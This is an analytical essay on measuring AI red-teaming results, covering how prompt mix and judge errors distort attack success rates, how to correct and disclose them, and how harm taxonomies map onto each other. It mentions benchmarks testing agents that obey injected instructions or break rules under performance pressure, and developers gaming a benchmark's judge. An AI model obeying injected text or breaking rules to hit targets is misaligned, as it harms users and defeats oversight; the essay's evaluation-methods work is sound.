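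### How the mix of categories reverses a ranking

Suppose a perfect judge tests two models on hate and medical advice. Model A fails on 2% of hate prompts and 20% of medical prompts, and model B fails on 4% and 16%. Which model looks safer depends on how many prompts come from each category:

| Share of prompts about hate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 67% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
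| 50% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Model A looks safer when more than two-thirds of the prompts concern hate; otherwise, model B does, even though neither model has changed and every figure in the table is correct.

A team may choose the mix of prompts without realising it. Suppose it writes the same number of prompts for each leaf of its taxonomy. If the taxonomy divides hate into five leaves and keeps medical advice as one, the ASRs are 5% for model A and 6% for model B. If it instead divides medical advice into five leaves and keeps hate as one, they are 17% and 14%. Writing equal numbers of prompts for each broad category also skews the mix, since few chatbots receive as many hateful requests as medical questions.

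If the report gives a separate rate for each category, a hospital can reweight the results to match its own users. A hospital that expects 80% of risky requests to concern medicine would get a rate of 16.4% for model A and 13.6% for model B. It would still need to consider severity, because the calculation counts an insult the same as advice to skip insulin.

The medical prompts may have been harder than the hate prompts, so Model A's rates of 2% for hate and 20% for medical advice do not show that its safeguards are weaker for medical advice. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They consider comparisons between categories reasonable when the prompts reflect what people actually ask.

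*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found that an unsuitable mix of tests had distorted an existing safety ranking of models. The ranking was based on an average of nine tests, seven of which measured whether models refused harmful requests and two of which measured whether their output contained harmful language. The researchers wrote new harmful requests and compared the resulting ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.016 when the average included all nine tests and 0.670 when it included only the seven refusal tests.

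The refusal tests unsurprisingly predicted the results better, because the new requests also measured refusal. The two language tests may still have measured something useful, but a buyer would have learned almost nothing from the average about how well models refuse harmful requests.

A judge's errors and the category mix can also combine. If each category c has a share w_c of the attempts and its own error rates, the formula becomes

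expected ASR = Σ w_c [TPR_c × θ_c + FPR_c × (1 − θ_c)].

Suppose model A fails on 2% of hate prompts and 20% of medical prompts, and model B fails on 4% and 16%. With equal numbers of each type of prompt, the true attack success rates are 11% for model A and 10% for model B. A judge that catches 90% of hateful responses, misses all dangerous medical advice, and raises no false alarms would report 0.9% and 1.8%. Model A would look twice as safe because the judge misses all its failures on medical prompts, where it fails most. Adding more medical prompts would make both models look even safer, since every added prompt would count as a failed attack.

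### Correcting a reported rate

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

θ = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the first example, it turns the reported 5.85% into (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%.

The correction is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose people label 200 responses as safe, and the judge flags ten of them. The estimated FPR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. An FPR of 2.7% would make the corrected rate 3.6%, while any FPR above 5.85% would make it negative. The team would know that most of its reported successes might be false, but not whether the true rate was zero or 3%. Under Lee's method of calculating uncertainty, uncertainty about the FPR matters far more than uncertainty about the TPR when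 θ is low, so most of the labelling effort should go into safe responses.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. In the first example, precision is 90/585, so the corrected ASR is 0.9%. The correction removes the false alarms but does not restore the ten successes the judge missed.

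Precision has to be measured on the same test, as the paper recommends, because it depends on how often attacks succeed. In a validation set where half the attacks succeeded, the judge from the first example would have 95% precision. Multiplying 5.85% by that figure would give 5.5%, which leaves almost all of the error.

When the success rate is low, it may be easier for people to read the flagged responses. In the first example, they would read 585 responses and confirm 90 as successes. They could also read a random 300 of the 9,415 responses the judge did not flag, and would most likely find no missed successes. If they found none, there would be at most about 94 missed successes in the whole set, at the 95% confidence level. The true rate would then be between 0.9% and about 1.8%, a much narrower range than the formula gave with 200 labels.

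A random sample could still leave out a small category in which the judge misses every success. If the ten missed successes were all bad advice about insulin, a sample of 300 would probably include none of them. The team should therefore draw extra responses from the categories it considers most dangerous.

### What a report must disclose

A report that gives an ASR, and not only examples of failures, needs enough detail for readers to work out what the figure measures. For the medical chatbot, the disclosures might look like this:

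| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm criterion | A reply fails if following it could injure the user, with or without a disclaimer |
| Results by category | Stopping a medicine: 12 failures in 500 attempts; wrong dose: 9 in 1,500 |
| Origin of the prompts | Two nurses wrote them, and a third checked that a bad answer to each could cause injury |
| Tries | One response to each prompt |
| Judge | The model and version, its full instructions and the score that counts as a failure |
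| Judge's errors | The judge flagged 60 replies; clinicians confirmed 21, and found no failures among 300 others |
| Gaps | No testing in Hindi and none with users under 18 |

Most of these items match recommendations from Chouldechova's or Wan's group. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend listing the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack being compared. Errors should also be listed separately for each category, given how much Timm's error rates differed between biology and cybersecurity. Raw counts are better than percentages because readers can calculate any error rate from them and see its denominator.

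Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one judge when comparing models or attacks. This would have exposed the reversal in their own experiment. It is less likely to expose a gap that the judges share, such as when two classifiers both lack a category for misinformation, so a red team should choose judges with different taxonomies.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* advises researchers to prefer a dedicated classifier over a general language model. Wan's results do not support that as a general rule, since GPT-4o with written criteria agreed best with the human labels and a classifier agreed worst. The type of judge seems to matter less than how well its criterion matches the intended one.

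MLCommons withholds its judge's instructions and component models because developers could otherwise train their systems to score well without becoming safer. It publishes the scoring rules and error rates, and shows the rest only to authorised reviewers. This is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark that many companies will try to do well on, as long as the published error rates were measured on the benchmark's own responses. A team that tests one chatbot once has much less reason to keep its judge's instructions secret.

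## Comparing results across taxonomies and the case for a common one

A hospital choosing between two chatbots could have a full report on each and still be unable to compare them. If one report gives a failure rate for "specialized advice" and the other for "health misinformation", the hospital can't tell which chatbot is more likely to give wrong advice about insulin. To make the results comparable, either someone has to work out how the categories correspond, or both red teams have to use the same list of categories.

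### Making a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. To make one, an analyst compares the definitions, pairs the categories that match, and decides what to do with the rest. Each prompt or failure then gets the new label that corresponds to its old one, often without anyone rereading it.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) explain in unusual detail how they mapped different labelling schemes onto a common one. They audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found at least ten non-equivalent schemes. One sorted posts into hateful, abusive and neutral, another scored toxicity on eight dimensions, and a third only marked posts as offensive or not. They mapped all of the schemes onto six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

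They matched each label to the framework's six categories using its definition in the source paper, not just its name. If a label covered two categories, they recorded it under both and flagged it. If it fitted none, they recorded it as outside the framework. They call a mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement", and they kept every original label so that readers who disagree can redo the mapping.

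What a crosswalk loses depends on how the categories line up:

| Relation | Example | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories merge | Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons become "physical harm" | The total is exact, but nobody can recover the two parts from it |
| One category splits | "Offensive" in a Hausa dataset covers both hate speech and harassment | The total doesn't show how much of each there was |
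| A category has no counterpart | A Kiswahili test of AI agents covers fraud and leaked data | The results drop out of the comparison |

The merger in the table comes from *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), which groups AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven categories to train a small safety classifier. To compare results with AILuminate, the researchers expand each category back into its original hazards, which they call "lossy but consistent". A response flagged for physical harm is therefore labelled as both violent crime and weapons, even if it involves only one of them. They merged some hazards because each had too little training data. As a result, child sexual exploitation shares a category with ordinary sexual content, although the classifier always gives child sexual exploitation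 the highest severity.

When one taxonomy splits a category that another keeps whole, a team can't calculate the narrower counts from the broad total. If a team records 60 "offensive" replies in 400 attempts, hate speech could account for anywhere from none to all of them. The team also doesn't know how many of the 400 attempts were aimed at hate speech, so someone has to reread the transcripts before it can calculate a failure rate.

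The Kiswahili test has 156 tasks and native speakers reviewed it, but it covers none of the six categories that Onuoha and colleagues use. They warn that someone could still take it as proof that Kiswahili safety has been evaluated. Their crosswalk also showed that neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content anywhere in the collection, a gap that no single dataset would have revealed.

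### Nine datasets and one Arabic benchmark

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, combined prompts from nine sources into an Arabic benchmark of 8,270 prompts, labelled with the MLCommons hazards that AILuminate uses. They publish every mapping, so readers can see where similar labels went to different places:

| Source | Original label | New category |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation | Others |
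| Arabic safeguard dataset | Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation | Specialized advice |
| LinguaSafe | Terrorism | Violent crimes |
| AraSafe | Terrorism or extremism | Others |
| X-Safety | Insult | Hate |
| HarmBench | Harassment and bullying | Others |

Some of these differences may be justified, since two datasets can use the same name for different things. But they make the benchmark's count of violent crimes depend partly on which dataset each prompt came from. The finished benchmark also leaves out specialized advice because automated judges could not reliably check for disclaimers, so it has no separate category for dangerous advice about insulin.

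The researchers placed ten of X-Safety's fourteen categories under "Others". X-Safety mixes kinds of harm, such as physical harm, with styles of attack, such as role play, and a list of hazards has no category for a style of attack. With a separate facet for attack style, the researchers could have kept that information.

After the mapping, two language models and several human reviewers checked the prompts. If a reviewer rejected a prompt's category, the prompt moved to "Others". This catches a prompt wrongly placed under hate, but the published procedure has no step for moving a prompt about terrorism out of "Others". A prompt left there by mistake doesn't count toward the benchmark's main figure, which is an average over the eleven named hazards.

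An average of this kind can depend heavily on one category. ALLaM 2, an Arabic language model, had an average attack success rate of 7.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic. Its rate for intellectual property rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, and without that category the model would have looked slightly safer in Moroccan Arabic. A crosswalk that sent copyright prompts to "Others" would therefore have reversed the apparent direction, although both differences are small enough to be chance.

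### Relabelling the items

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo, a test for safety classifiers, from 32,460 items in nine datasets. They merged the datasets' categories into 19 and then 15. They decided a crosswalk was inadequate because mapping the old labels directly brought "mismatch and noise", and some sources had labelled items only as safe or unsafe, so they had no category to map.

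The researchers therefore relabelled every item. Three language models from different companies judged each one independently, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The three models agreed on 20,133 items, or 62%, though they could all have made the same mistake. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

Relabelling showed that 35% of the unsafe items belonged to more than one category, which a crosswalk from single-label datasets would have missed. But relabelling could not fix gaps in the new list. None of GuardZoo's 15 categories is for medical advice, so an annotator would probably put the insulin reply under "misinformation on ethics, laws, and safety".

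Labels inherited from existing benchmarks are sometimes good enough for comparing results. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps several benchmarks' categories onto eight dimensions of harm without relabelling any prompts. It compares two conditions using the same prompts with the same labels, so a mislabelled prompt counts under the same heading in both. When a buyer compares two products tested on different prompts, the labelling errors can differ between them.

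A team that can't relabel everything could relabel a random sample and publish the crosswalk's error rate. If the relabelers chose the same category as the crosswalk for 240 of 300 sampled items, the crosswalk would be right about 80% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 75% to 84%. As with a judge's errors, the team should report the crosswalk's errors separately for each category.

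### Unstable rankings of AI agents

Even without any crosswalk, a buyer might hope that different safety tests would at least rank models similarly. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents and ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target. The unsafe rates for five of the models were:

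| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. For the eleven models that completed every test, W was 0.10. W would average 0.25 for four random rankings, so there is no sign that the benchmarks rank models similarly.

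Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory verdicts on safety. But the four tests cover three different risks, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction. A low W therefore doesn't mean that the tests contradict each other. InjecAgent also does little to rank the models, because ten of the twelve scored zero.

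The AgentDojo column needs checking as well. The researchers calculated it by subtracting AgentDojo's security score from 1, which gave three well-guarded models a failure rate of 100%. If the security score counted successful attacks, those models would have resisted every attack, and W would be about 0.5 on the published figures. The researchers point out that most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces rank the models similarly, but this doesn't rule out a reversed score, because the reversal would affect all of them.

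The results for Qwen 3.5 Plus avoid both problems. It failed half of the AgentDojo tests, which is true whether the score counts passes or failures, and none of the 50 InjecAgent tests. Both benchmarks measure prompt injection, so a shared taxonomy would put the 50% and 0% failure rates under the same heading. The difference must come from how the benchmarks test prompt injection, which a list of risks doesn't specify.

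### The case for one standard

The case for a standard taxonomy is that it would make results comparable, let teams share tools, and give regulators something definite to refer to.

Comparability is the most obvious benefit of a common taxonomy. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that an improvised taxonomy produces verdicts that nobody can compare across systems. They could not score their classifier directly against several others because those used different hazard lists. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, also complain that no agreed list of harms exists. They propose a new one of more than 66 types, so other researchers now have another list to map.

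A common standard would help even if every team kept its own taxonomy. Connecting every pair of ten taxonomies takes 45 crosswalks, but connecting each one to a standard takes only ten. However, comparing two teams' results through the standard involves two mappings, which can lose detail. If both teams separate threats from bullying but the standard merges them, the comparison loses that distinction.

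The results for Qwen show that shared headings are not enough to make results comparable. Teams also need the same or equally difficult prompts, the same number of tries, and judges with known error rates. Li, Fung and colleagues therefore recommend shared risk categories, a common set of eight to ten benchmarks, and minimum reporting standards. The common benchmarks would improve comparability more than the shared categories would.

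The second premise, about tools, has better support. On GuardZoo, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B distinguished safe from unsafe items with 70% accuracy as released. But its average score for naming the right categories was 4 out of 100, because it had been trained on a different list of categories. After training on GuardZoo's labels, its accuracy rose to 88% and its category score to 69. A shared list would spare teams much of this retraining, but it would also spread any mistake in the list to every tool built on it.

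A law or contract that requires testing for "harmful content" leaves developers to decide what that means. A published standard would let a regulator name the categories and check them. But laws have their own categories, which have to be matched to the standard's. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) includes a crosswalk from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to AILuminate's hazards. Its pairing of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with indiscriminate weapons is straightforward, but it pairs cyber offence with intellectual property and privacy violations, while Abdelnasser and colleagues put cyberattacks under nonviolent crimes. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers might not copy or reveal anything, so a regulator relying on the first crosswalk could look for it in the wrong results.

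The EU code also lists loss of control over AI systems as a risk, and AILuminate has no hazard for it. A standard would therefore reduce the number of crosswalks regulators need but not eliminate them, and countries with different laws would need different crosswalks.

### The case for local and participatory lists

People who favour local taxonomies point out that harms differ between languages, legal systems and communities. Onuoha and colleagues include a small test, with 14 prompts per language, in which a model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 40% in Hausa. For Karnak 1, another Arabic model in SalamahBench, the average attack success rate was 21.5% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.4% across five regional varieties. These results are a reason to test in more languages, but testers could do that using a standard list with a facet for language.

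Differences in what counts as harm are harder to accommodate. To fit one dataset to the MLCommons hazards, Abdelnasser and colleagues classified its prompts on human rights, regional issues and controversial historical events as "non-harm". That is defensible, because discussing a massacre is not in itself harmful. But the dataset's creators had included these topics for Arabic-speaking users, and a false account of a recent massacre could endanger people where the conflict continues. Someone who knows the region is better placed to tell harmless discussion from a dangerous false account.

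Annotators with local knowledge can still disagree, however. XTREMESPEECH, another dataset in the survey by Onuoha and colleagues, used local fact-checkers and has a category for speech that could incite communal or political violence. In its Kenyan portion, agreement between annotators was 0.13, close to chance.

Another argument is that teams using a shared list will miss the same hazards. If every team tests the same twelve, nobody may notice a thirteenth. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, most of whom work for a Brazilian technology company, added leaks of confidential business information to their list because no public standard covered them. But teams with separate lists can also miss the same hazard. None of the 40 agent benchmarks tests what happens when an agent summarises a long conversation to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting", even though their designers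 worked largely independently. Separate lists therefore help only if the people writing them have different experience.

The objection about power is that whoever writes the list decides what counts as a failure. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that members of the public at such events can usually only evaluate systems that companies have already built, with no say in systems still under development. Similarly, when a company invites volunteers to attack a chatbot but gives them a finished list of harms, the volunteers have no say in what is on the list.

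Singh and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races because Google had added terms to users' prompts to make images of people more diverse. A red team whose list of harms included "lack of diversity" would have passed those pictures, while one whose list included "historical falsehood" would have failed them. Singh and colleagues describe the public argument that followed as a disagreement about how models should behave, which better labelling could not have settled.

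They also warn against treating the public as a single group with one set of interests. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that democracy works by bringing conflicting interests into the open. For a taxonomy, that would mean publishing which categories people disputed and who objected. Their interviews show why practitioners want wider participation but can't show how many more failures it would find.

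Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) tried to put participation into practice in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and often overlook the public. They based their own on earlier taxonomies and a large collection of documented incidents, then refined it with experts and tested it with crowdsourced annotators. They also designed it to work alongside other taxonomies, so a participatory taxonomy can still allow comparison. But testing whether people can apply a category gives them less influence than letting them propose or reject one.

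### A common core with local facets

A compromise would combine a short, fixed core of categories for reporting, facets and categories that each team adds locally, and open-ended testing for harms on neither list. For the medical chatbot, the core might include medical advice, tested with the same prompts on every product. A hospital in Lucknow could add facets for Hindi and for users under 18, and ask diabetes nurses to spend a day testing whatever worried them. The insulin reply would count under medical advice in the core, and the facets would show who was at risk.

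If each local category fits entirely inside a core one, the local failures can be added up to give a core total. If a local category straddles two core categories, its failures would have to be split between them, so the team should divide the category before testing begins. The hospital should also report results from the common prompts separately, because a total that includes its own extra prompts can't be compared with anyone else's.

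If a taxonomy combines a common core with local appendices, someone must still decide which categories belong in the core. Buyers can compare products only on the core categories, so developers have most reason to improve those. They may never fix a community's worst problem if it appears only in a local appendix. A rule for moving local categories into the core would help, but if it required a harm to appear in several countries, it would exclude any harm confined to one small language, however serious.

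This approach is also expensive, because the core prompts need translating and checking in every language, and the local ones need people who can write and judge them. Such people may be scarcest in the places that would gain most from local categories. Onuoha and colleagues found that much of the material for Hausa and Swahili was machine-translated or recycled. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items was built from three datasets they had already counted. A report could therefore list many local facets with very little new testing behind them.

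Open-ended testing finds examples but doesn't produce comparable rates, and its testers may drift towards familiar attacks, as testers did in earlier exercises. If the nurses find the insulin failure in one chatbot and another group of nurses doesn't find it in a second, the hospital can't conclude that the second is safer. To compare the two, it would have to turn the discovery into a fixed set of prompts and try them on both.

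The core will also need revising as new harms appear, and each revision interrupts comparisons over time. When MLCommons merged its elections category into specialized advice, an analyst could combine old results to match the new category but could not split new results to match the old ones. A team can keep results comparable across such a change by labelling one round of transcripts under both versions and publishing both sets of figures. If a revision adds a harm that nobody had tested for, comparisons for that harm have to start from the year of the revision.
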